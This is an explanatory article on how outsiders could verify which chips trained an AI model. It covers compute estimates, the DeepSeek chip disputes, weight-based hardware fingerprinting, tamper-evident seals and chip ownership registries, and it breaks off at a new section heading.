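# Verifying which AI chips were used to train a model

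## What must be shown about the chips behind a training run

Verifying the chips behind an AI model means checking a developer's statement about the hardware it used for training. A developer might state that it used ten thousand chips of a certain kind, in a certain building, for two months. A regulator, a customer or a foreign government may want independent evidence. The finished model helps them little, since it is a file of numbers that doesn't record which machines produced it. The evidence has to come from purchase records, the chips themselves, the buildings that house them and the logs of the run.

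Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of the general problem in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They defined "verifiable claims" as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge by evidence and argument. This standard is looser than mathematical proof and realistic for hardware. They complained that the field had no common way of reporting how much computing a project used. They pointed out that with one, an auditor could ask how an organisation used any computing power beyond what it reported for a project.

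### Chips, clusters and runs

From here on, "chip" means an accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, which would take one chip far too long. Developers therefore use fast links to join thousands of chips into a cluster that trains the model as if it were a single machine.

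A cluster usually fills one building or campus, but it can be spread more widely. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this method can scale to the largest models.

In a training run, the cluster repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights) a little each time. Developers measure the data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A finished model often has several runs behind it, including a long first one, shorter ones that refine the result, and failed attempts, so which chips trained the model depends on which runs are counted.

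### Who wants to know

Export-control enforcers have the most immediate interest in knowing which chips trained a model. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Ansari points out that the controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and notice when it passes through a third country, but provide no way to do either. American lawmakers have proposed location checks to fill part of that gap. When a company produces a strong model that it should not have had the chips to train, that suggests restricted chips reached it. This suspicion lay behind the dispute over the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

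Regulators have set thresholds based on how much computation a training run uses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari observes that both regimes relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

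No treaty limits AI training, so for states the matter is still hypothetical. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to restrain their own AI development unless they can trust that others are doing the same, so any such treaty might depend on verification. They are concerned with uses of thousands of chips for multiple months.

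Customers may want verification for more ordinary reasons. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a cloud customer who wants assurance that the provider is not secretly running a weaker model than the one it advertised. A public body buying a model might also want to know that the developer acquired its chips lawfully. Chip designers can have an interest in verification too. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that buyers have wired together large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips to train AI, against the company's terms of service.

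### One sentence, five claims

Suppose a developer declares, "We trained the model on 10,000 H100-class chips at one site over 60 days." The H100 is a data-centre GPU from Nvidia. The example is small by the standards of the largest developers, since O'Gara and colleagues put a typical frontier cluster at more than 100,000 H100s, but it is large enough to cross the European threshold. The verifier (whoever checks the declaration) must examine five claims, each of which can be true while the next is false.

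- *Type*: the chips were H100s. This can be true although the developer hands over the serial numbers of 10,000 lawfully bought H100s and trains on 10,000 smuggled ones.
- *Identity*: the chips were these individual chips. The list of serial numbers can be right while 4,000 of the chips stood in another country.
- *Place*: the chips were at the declared site. They can have stood there for all 60 days answering customers' questions to a chatbot, while the training happened somewhere else.
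- *Use*: the chips carried out this training run. All 10,000 can have worked on it, together with 5,000 more that the developer left out.
- *Completeness*: no other chips took part. Even this can hold while the first claim fails, if the developer used no hidden chips but the declared ones were a different model.

The parties named above differ in how much they need each of the five. An export-control officer looking for a diverted shipment needs only identity and place, and may not care what the chips were computing. A regulator with a threshold cares about the total, so use and completeness matter most and serial numbers hardly matter. The parties to a treaty would probably need all five.

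Completeness differs from the other four because no amount of evidence about the declared chips can establish it. Baker and colleagues make the same main distinction, between checking declared uses of computing power and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They split the second task into accounting for all the work of the data centres the verifier knows about and ruling out the existence of others.

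### What 10,000 chips can do in 60 days

A rough check on the declaration needs only multiplication. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, gives two ways to estimate the computing that went into a model. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula multiplies by 6 because each parameter requires about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) when data passes forward through the model, and about four more when the correction passes back. The formula suits "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. A model with 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 2 × 10^25 operations.

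The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reach. NVIDIA advertises a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the multiplications by zero. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet (2024), the speed without sparsity is half that, so the Commission uses 989 trillion for H.

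Sixty days are 5.18 million seconds. At the theoretical peak the declared site could thus perform 10,000 × 5.18 million × 989 trillion operations, or about 5 × 10^25. No real run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent the total is about 2 × 10^25, which matches the 200-billion-parameter model above, and the run would cross the European threshold on its thirtieth day. (The Commission's own worked examples assume 50 per cent, which would give 2.6 × 10^25.)

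The comparison can expose a bad declaration. Had the developer announced 300 billion parameters and 22 trillion tokens, the run would have needed about 4 × 10^25 operations, or 77 per cent of the site's peak, and a verifier would reasonably suspect that it used more chips or more days than declared. But the developer may have used 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast, and the same run would then need only 39 per cent of the 8-bit peak. The check is therefore of little use until the verifier knows which number format the developer used.

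Agreement between the two estimates proves even less, because many different clusters could produce the same total. Five thousand H100s would do the same work in 120 days, and about 33,000 of Nvidia's older A100s would do it in 60 days at the speed the Commission assumes for them. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure. That margin is reasonable for applying a threshold but too wide for counting chips, because 30 per cent of the total in the example is the output of 3,000 chips for the whole run.

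The total also depends on what counts as part of the training run. For models with systemic risk, the European Commission includes the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments whose results the developer discarded, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learned. A chip at a second site used only to generate private training data therefore belongs in the European total, but a developer could honestly overlook it when listing "the chips we trained on". Nobody can test whether such a list is complete until the run has been defined.

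### Hashes, signatures, certificates and challenges

Much of the evidence discussed later consists of digital messages, and a few cryptographic tools determine how far a verifier can rely on them.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string calculated from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give a verifier the hash of a training log while keeping the log secret. When the developer later reveals the log, the verifier can recalculate the hash to check whether anyone has altered the log since. This check can't detect a log that was already false when the developer hashed it.

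A digital signature shows who issued a message. The signer holds a private key, a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A certificate is a signed statement by someone the verifier already trusts, such as a chip's manufacturer, that a certain public key belongs to a certain device.

A signature can show that a message is genuine, but not that it is being used on the right chip or for the first time. O'Gara and colleagues illustrate this with a proposal for chips that run at full speed only under licence. The licensing body signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, so forged licences are rejected. But the owner could still use one genuine licence twice, or use it on a second chip. Each licence therefore also carries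 a serial number, which must be higher than the last one used, and the identifier of the one chip it is for. Similarly, a genuine signed message about training is weak evidence unless something ties it to the right chip and the right moment. This tie is the *binding* of the evidence.

Verifiers usually use a one-time challenge to establish when a chip's reply was made. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip must include it in a reply signed with its private key. A recording of an earlier reply contains the wrong number and fails. A correct reply shows that someone with access to the private key answered just now, but it does not show where the key is or that it is still only in the chip.

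### Whom the verifier is up against

The amount of evidence needed depends on who might want to fake it. A careless firm with an out-of-date inventory isn't trying to deceive anyone, and an ordinary audit should find most of its mistakes. Ansari sorts deliberate evaders into three tiers.

Tier 1 consists of commercial actors who want to escape reporting duties or licence costs. They work mostly through software, for example by altering a chip's firmware (its built-in control program) or disguising one kind of computation as another. Existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle counter them. Tier 2 consists of well-resourced groups outside government, such as a large smuggling network, that operate where the authorities leave them alone. They can also attack some chips physically, for instance by extracting secrets from tiny variations in power use. Tier 3 consists of states,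 whose laboratories can open a chip and edit its circuits.

All three own or hold the chips in question. Manufacturers designed most current chip protections to shield the user from outsiders, but here the user is the suspect and has months of undisturbed access to the hardware.

Ansari argues that chips should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-proof measures as those that make tampering impossible within the means of any relevant attacker, which is a very high bar when the attacker is a state. Tamper-resistant measures make tampering too expensive for some attackers but not others. Tamper-evident measures do not prevent tampering, but they let an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply. Ansari compares this standard to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors cannot stop a state from diverting nuclear material but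 can make it hard to do so unnoticed. The argument rests partly on scale, since even a capable state could hardly open and edit thousands of chips one at a time, and the running example involves 10,000.

The argument seems right for attacks that someone must repeat on every chip, but it is weaker when one success compromises many chips. For this reason, Ansari regards a compromised supply chain as the more serious threat from states. A flaw inserted during design or manufacture would be present in the whole production run, so an inspector could not find it by comparing chips from that run. O'Gara and colleagues also note that the microscopes and ion beams used for physical attacks are getting cheaper.

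Also, tamper evidence deters only attackers who mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt an earlier distinction between covertly adversarial settings, where attackers will spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and openly adversarial settings, where they don't care about being discovered. Even in an openly adversarial setting, a broken seal still shows the other parties that the declaration is no longer reliable. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

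## Developers' statements and the DeepSeek dispute

Most of what outsiders know about the chips used to train a model comes from its developer. Such statements are easy to make, and outsiders usually can't check them. They also vary widely in detail. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it published the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours they ran. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates* that the company's paper on R1, the reasoning model that followed a month later, gave no computing figures.

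Many developers name or describe the type of chip they used without identifying individual chips. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* includes several examples. It was published in November 2026 by Unemployment Labs, a small research group under the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, said that it used Nvidia's H800 chips for its Kimi K2 model. In its report on its own Nemotron-3 Ultra, Nvidia names the GB200 chip for one phase of training. Meituan says that it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", which means the chips were specialised for AI but doesn't identify their manufacturer.

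### What the rules ask for

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document the computing used for training (for example as a number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. It doesn't require the provider to identify the chips, by serial number or otherwise. A provider that doesn't know the energy figure may derive it from the computing figure, in which case neither figure can be used to check the other. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice covers much of the same information and how the provider measured the computing, but it doesn't include serial numbers either.

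The 2023 US order, since revoked, relied partly on cloud companies. According to Ansari, these companies had to report clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which is roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The UK relies on voluntary evaluations agreed with developers and has no independent check on their figures either.

### Testing the figures for V3

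The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is more useful than most such documents because it contains enough numbers to test. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips to comply with the American export rules of the time. DeepSeek reports a total of 2.788 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). The main training run took 2.664 million of these, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and refining it afterwards took 5,000.

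These figures are consistent with one another. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens and 14.8 trillion tokens, which multiply to 2.664 million chip-hours. Divided among 2,048 chips, that is about 1,300 hours each, or 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that the main run took less than two months. This consistency is mildly reassuring, but a developer could easily invent figures that agree.

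A better test is whether the chips could have done the work in the time. V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which divides most of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so the smaller number goes into the training-compute formula:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 operations

The main run lasted 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.59 billion chip-seconds. Each chip must therefore have averaged:

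3.29 × 10^24 ÷ 9.59 × 10^9 ≈ 343 trillion operations a second

Patel and colleagues say that an H800 computes as fast as an H100, so its 16-bit peak is about 989 trillion operations a second. The average is 35 per cent of that peak. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high and the average is 17 per cent of it. The true utilisation is between these two percentages.

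That range is believable. Unemployment Labs assume 35 per cent when they estimate the size of training runs, and their method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. But their estimate starts from DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data, so it doesn't independently confirm the chip count.

If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, each chip would have needed to average about 6,200 trillion operations a second, three times its 8-bit peak, so the figures would have failed the test.

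The total is also only a third of the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the Annex XI documentation unless they carry systemic risk. A model of V3's size with openly published weights could therefore cause an international dispute about chips even if its developer did not have to give the AI Office any documentation about them.

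### Why the sums cannot identify the chips

The same numbers fit other chips. Training on 2,048 H100s at 35 per cent of their peak would have taken exactly the same number of chip-hours. The calculation leaves out the speed of the links between chips, which is a serious gap for an export-control officer because the H800's slower links made it legal to sell to China when the H100 was not.

A larger number of older chips, about 6,800 A100s, could also have completed the main run in the same 54 days. Patel and colleagues report that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions. There is no particular reason to think that DeepSeek used them for V3, but a developer that knows the total number of operations can convert it into chip-hours for any chip it chooses, and the arithmetic will still be consistent.

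The figures also cover only V3's official training and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, exclude earlier research and small-scale experiments. Many commentators missed this when they quoted the training cost of $5.6 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Patel and colleagues objected that just one of the techniques behind V3 had taken a team several months and many chip-hours to develop.

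### Owning, having access, using

The first public challenges to DeepSeek's account concerned how many chips it had. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Heise online's article *DeepSeek* suggests that this may have been a misunderstanding. Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, so 50,000 Hopper chips need not include many H100s. The H20 is a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China after the United States tightened its export rules.

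Patel and colleagues made the more careful estimate in January 2025. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that it had ordered many more H20s. They referred readers to SemiAnalysis's separate Accelerator Model for the details, so outsiders can check little from the article itself.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's account of V3, because it counts the chips DeepSeek had access to, not the chips it owned or used for a particular model. By this count, DeepSeek had access to nearly five times as many H800s as it said it used, but Patel and colleagues point out that AI companies have far more chips than they commit to any one training run. They also say that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, that the chips were not all in one place, and that the two companies used them for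 financial trading, answering users' queries and research as well as training. Whatever the 10,000 H100s were used for, there would still be the question of how a Chinese company got access to them.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further, concluding that DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips restricted from export to China to develop its model, according to the news site Asianet Newsable. This may be consistent with DeepSeek's account, because the United States had also restricted the H800, the chip DeepSeek said it used, by the time the committee reported. The important question is whether DeepSeek acquired the chips before or after the restriction, but neither the committee's conclusion, as reported there, nor DeepSeek's chip-hours shows this.

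Nvidia sided with DeepSeek, telling Reuters in June 2025 that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia wasn't neutral, since a finding of illegal sales would have hurt it. But it could know things that DeepSeek's critics could not, because a manufacturer can check its sales records to see who first bought a chip and when, though not what the chip later computed.

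In 2026 Unemployment Labs found numerical traces in V3's published weights that match a Hopper chip. The traces support DeepSeek's statement over the hypothetical A100 cluster, at least for the start of the run. But H800s, H100s and H200s all leave the same traces, so the finding fits DeepSeek's account and Wang's equally well.

### The chips behind V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026 and gave a vaguer public account of the hardware than it had before. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether they fell under export bans. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, said its chips were used for some of V4's training.

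There were already allegations that Chinese developers had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which need an American licence for export to China. According to Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 of them. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate the smuggling scheme described in the report. In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, a Blackwell type, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Kratsios cited American intelligence sources, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. Outsiders could not examine the evidence for either allegation.

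Unemployment Labs' analysis is different because it relies on files anyone can download. Before training begins, software fills the model with starting values from a random-number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. PyTorch, the software framework that many developers use, divides this job among thousands of parallel threads on the chip, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has.

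The number of workers determines where each value goes in the model. Kasanmascheff repeats a simplified example from the analysis, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Training then overwrites most of the values. A few stay almost unchanged, such as those for words or symbols that never occurred in the training data, and others keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces, then tested it on weights he had kept out of the search.

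| Chips | Processing units | Parallel workers | DeepSeek models that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 | V3 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | V4-Flash |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | V4-Pro |

The evidence is strongest for V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. DePue ran ordinary PyTorch on a real B300 and compared the results with 469 groups of surviving values. The chip reproduced 445 of them exactly. An H100 reproduced V3's surviving values but not V4-Flash's, and the B300 did not reproduce V3's. The matches disappeared when he changed the seed by one.

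Chance is a poor explanation for this. Unemployment Labs calculate that the best accidental match in a search this large would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while their strongest results for the six Blackwell models are between 49 and 1,385 above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware.

DePue found one other chip that can produce the same layouts as the Blackwell chips. AMD's MI300X, which the United States also restricts, does so when only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units are switched on. But Nvidia and AMD chips carry out one calculation slightly differently. The two makes give different answers for 377 of the surviving values in V4-Flash, and the published weights matched Nvidia's answer in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

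This test was inconclusive for V4-Pro. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for that model, since DeepSeek would have had to set up its chips in the same odd way throughout the cluster. That seems reasonable, but it relies on what engineers normally do rather than on a measurement.

Soha's Vietnamese news article *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. It also cites a 14 November analysis that found the public code lacked the data for V4-Pro. According to the article, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results, but he does not name them.

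### From starting values to training

A Blackwell trace in the starting values doesn't prove that Blackwell chips trained the model. Creating those values is a tiny part of the work, and a developer could do it on one machine and train on another. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, notes that press coverage was unclear on this point. Fernholz's TechCrunch article stated that the companies had trained their models on the restricted chips, whereas Unemployment Labs claim only that the trace supports that inference. The trace does support it, since it is simplest to create the starting values on the cluster that will use them, but it can't show whether the developer changed hardware partway through training.

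So Huawei's claim about V4 could also be true. DeepSeek might have started training a model on Blackwell chips and done later stages on Huawei's. It is also easy to confuse DeepSeek's own training with later training by others. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that a Huawei-led team used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to refine a DeepSeek model, a claim that came through the Shenzhen government. If so, the team trained a version of the model on Huawei chips, but that isn't evidence of which chips DeepSeek used to create it.

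The number of Blackwell chips is even less certain. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for V4-Flash is 1,000 to 1,500 chips over six to eight weeks, with a full range of 250 to 4,500. For V4-Pro, the group estimates 2,000 to 2,500 chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. These figures assume that the chips that created the starting values also did all the training. Owen notes that the group expresses little confidence in them.

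It is also unclear who owned the chips and where they were, and both matter legally. Buying Blackwell chips for use in China requires a licence, but Chinese companies may legally rent time on them in another country, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, as far as its writer could tell. The published weights look the same whether the chips were bought or rented. The best-supported conclusion is that DeepSeek had access to at least some Blackwell chips when it began V4-Flash. DeepSeek probably trained the model on them, but this is unproven, and whether it broke any export rule is unknown.

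### What would have settled the dispute

For V3, the most useful record would have been the log from the software that assigns work to the cluster's machines, which lists the servers used on each of the run's 54 days. An inspector could then read the serial numbers of the chips in those servers and ask Nvidia or the server maker when it sold them and to whom. Together these records would show which chips were used in the run and when they were bought, which nobody established in the public dispute.

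An inspector could have told the H800 from the H100 with a simple test, timing how fast data passes between two chips in the same server, because the H800's links are slower. But this works only on the servers the company chooses to show, and the inspector would still need the log to know that those servers had trained V3.

For V4, investigators would first need to establish where the Blackwell chips were. If DeepSeek rented them, the data centre's owner probably has much of the evidence already. Ansari points out that cloud providers routinely record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with how much power, for billing. DeepSeek's saved copies of the partly trained model, with a record of which cluster produced each one, would show whether and when training moved from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

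DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the core training hardware for its next model, V5, in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. If DeepSeek then says it trained V5 only on Chinese chips, verifying that claim will require ruling out all other chips. A Blackwell trace in the weights would cast serious doubt on the claim, but finding none would prove little. DePue found no recognisable trace in V4.1-Flash, for example, and that result does not show which chips trained it.

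## Serial numbers, seals and ownership records

Serial numbers could have helped settle the dispute over DeepSeek's chips only if they matched the chips inside the servers and the sales records were still accurate after any resales. Smugglers undermine both conditions. The cases that American prosecutors have brought since 2025 involve false labels, false paperwork and, allegedly, thousands of dummy servers.

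### What the number is attached to

A chip reaches a data centre inside several layers of other equipment. The *die* is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. A manufacturer cuts it from a wafer and seals it, usually together with memory, in a *package*, which is the object most people would call the chip. An H100 package typically sits on its own small board, eight of these boards share a server, and servers fill a rack. The seller ships the servers in crates.

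Any of these layers can carry a tag, which here means anything attached to a chip or server to identify it, but a tag identifies only the layer it is attached to. The 10,000 chips in the running example would fill 1,250 servers. A verifier who checks the label on every server learns where the cases are, but the labels will still match if someone has moved the boards inside them to another building.

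Tags deeper inside the hardware are harder to move but harder to read. Nobody can transfer a number from one die to another, but an inspector has to open the package or query the chip electronically to read it. An inspector can read a sticker on a crate from across a room, but the sticker is useless once somebody unpacks the crate. A good record therefore also lists which parts are inside which, from the die up to the rack, so that an inspector can open a few servers and check them against the record.

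| Tag | Usual place | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Package, board, server case or box | People can remove, copy or cover it |
| Electronic identifier | The die, or a memory chip on the board | The owner's software can report a false number |
| Tamper-evident seal | Server case, rack door or crate | Someone may replace it with a copy; honest repairs break it too |
| Radio tag | Board, server case or crate | It can come loose, and simple ones are easy to copy |
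| Hidden tracker | Crate or packaging | The buyer may find it, or throw it away with the packaging |

An electronic identifier is the best of these for telling individual chips apart, because the manufacturer can write it permanently into the silicon. However, inspectors usually have to read it through a computer that the chip's owner controls. Unless the chip signs its answer with its own secret key, they can't tell whether the owner's software has changed the number.

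A seal, unlike a printed number, gives evidence about the time between two visits. The inspector attaches it, records its individual pattern and returns later to check that it is intact. If it is, probably nobody has opened the case in between. Seals would suit the 60-day claim well were it not for repairs, which a cluster of 10,000 chips needs many times in 60 days. Each repair breaks a seal for an innocent reason, and somebody trustworthy has to be there to attach a new one.

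Radio tags mostly save labour. Each tag sends its number to a nearby scanner, so an inspector can take stock of an aisle without reading every label. But the scan only lists tags, and someone could have taken them off the servers. A tracker hidden in the packaging reports its position and can show an investigator that a crate addressed to Malaysia went somewhere else. It is more useful for catching smugglers than for checking a declaration, because it no longer shows where the servers are once they are unpacked.

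### One chip from wafer to scrap

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a "chip owner directory" that lists the owner of every specialised AI chip. Inspectors would use it to choose which chips to examine and to check that nobody has built up a secret stockpile. The directory depends on a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each chip and when.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour monitoring both chips and data centres, but they expect chips to be the more reliable target. They argue that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, that covert data centres may be hard to find, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

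The record of one H100 from the running example would begin at the fabrication plant, which makes dozens of identical dies on each wafer. The plant has to count its wafers and dies, which looks feasible. Shavit notes that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the sizes used for efficient AI training. He suggests recording continuous video of the key machines, modelled on nuclear fuel monitoring. Governments could detect a new plant by tracking sales of the lithography machines that print the circuits.

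Next the wafer is cut and packaged, often at another company. This industry is less concentrated, so Shavit wants secure and verifiable transport at every step. If a wafer or die disappeared, the most recent holder would be responsible. The registry also has to record the type of chip at this stage, because Nvidia made the H100 and the H800 from the same die design, and a count of dies can't show how many of each exist.

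A server maker then mounts the finished chip on a board and installs the board in a server. This is the time to record which chip is in which case. A distributor may hold the server for a few weeks, and most people who handle it during that time see only a box and shipping papers. When the server reaches its final owner, the registry links the chip's unique number to that owner.

The owner of a chip may later sell it. An Nvidia spokesman said the company's export-control system already tracks all GPU transactions, including older chips on secondary markets, as Maruccia (2025) reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*. If that is accurate, Nvidia holds much of the data a registry would need, although the smuggling cases suggest that its tracking has gaps. The registry would have to keep old entries as well as the current owner's name, because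 the legality of a sale can depend on its date. The Wire China notes that in December 2025, prosecutors announced a smuggling case on the same day that the government began to allow sales of the chip model that made up much of the shipments.

Repairs make the record harder to keep accurate. A technician may replace a faulty chip or move a good one to another server, and if nobody reports the change, an honest owner will fail the next inspection. The manufacturer's repair staff could provide useful updates because they handle the chips themselves. They will rarely see smuggled chips, though, since Nvidia says it doesn't repair restricted products.

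A record of a chip's destruction is the easiest entry to falsify, because no one can inspect a chip that no longer exists. Shavit proposes that the verifier investigate any owner who reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition. An inspector could also insist on seeing worn-out chips before the owner scraps them.

He would exempt the few data-centre chips that individuals buy, provided they remain a small fraction of the total. That would save a lot of paperwork, but a smuggler could split a large order into exempt purchases by using a network of straw purchasers, people who buy in their own name for someone else. Prosecutors allege that smugglers in one of the cases below used straw purchasers.

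### Making the totals agree

A registry can be accurate about every chip it contains and still omit some. To find omissions, a verifier compares it with production:

chips made = chips with owners + chips in transit or stock + chips destroyed + chips unaccounted for

In a hypothetical example, a plant processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, for a total of 60,000 dies. Tests reject 15,000, and another 2,000 fail after packaging, so 43,000 finished chips should exist. The registry lists 41,500 with owners, 900 with server makers and distributors, and 200 destroyed, for a total of 42,600. The 400 missing chips are enough for 50 eight-chip servers.

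The discrepancy of 400 may come from clerical errors, late reports or theft, and the calculation can't show which. It also depends on the factory's own figures being accurate. If the plant had overstated its rejects by three per cent, 450 working dies could have been diverted without changing the result. A verifier therefore has to see the rejected dies counted and destroyed, a less obvious step than watching the good ones.

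The other half of the reconciliation takes place in the data centres. Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is absent and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding every one in place is about:

(1 − f)^n

If 4,000 of the 10,000 declared chips were in another country, *f* would be 0.4, and checking six chips would give the inspector a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 100 were absent, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance. These figures hold only if the inspector chooses which chips to check, the owner has no time to bring chips back, and the inspector can tell a real chip from an imitation. Shavit proposes combining this check with the random inspections in which verifiers read the chips' activity logs.

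Random checks of registered chips can't find unregistered ones. Any registry would start with a large gap, because manufacturers have been selling chips for years without a registry. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. The registry would become more complete as these chips aged and fell behind newer ones. Until then, a developer could own a substantial cluster of unregistered chips.

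### Who would keep the registry

Nvidia could run a registry at the lowest cost because it already has the serial numbers of the chips it sells. But it earns money from the sales that a registry might expose, and its staff are a possible weak point. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that concealed illegal exports of AI servers to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two employees of the server maker Supermicro, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, they involve people whose entries a registry would rely on.

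A national government might be stricter with the companies, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept its word in a treaty dispute. Shavit proposes a consortium of governments that would act for all verifiers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of its members. Both the verifiers and the companies and states under inspection would need to trust the directory. Verifiers would worry about missing chips, and chip owners about leaks, since the directory would show how much computing power each owner had and perhaps where it was.

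A consortium could publish a hash of the registry every day. This would expose any later change to an old entry, but it wouldn't detect a sale report that was false from the start.

No such body exists, and setting one up would require the cooperation of the few countries that host the important factories and of those that buy the most chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make this easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must take part. But the excluded governments, which a treaty would most need to reassure, may see less reason to help.

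### The relabelled chips

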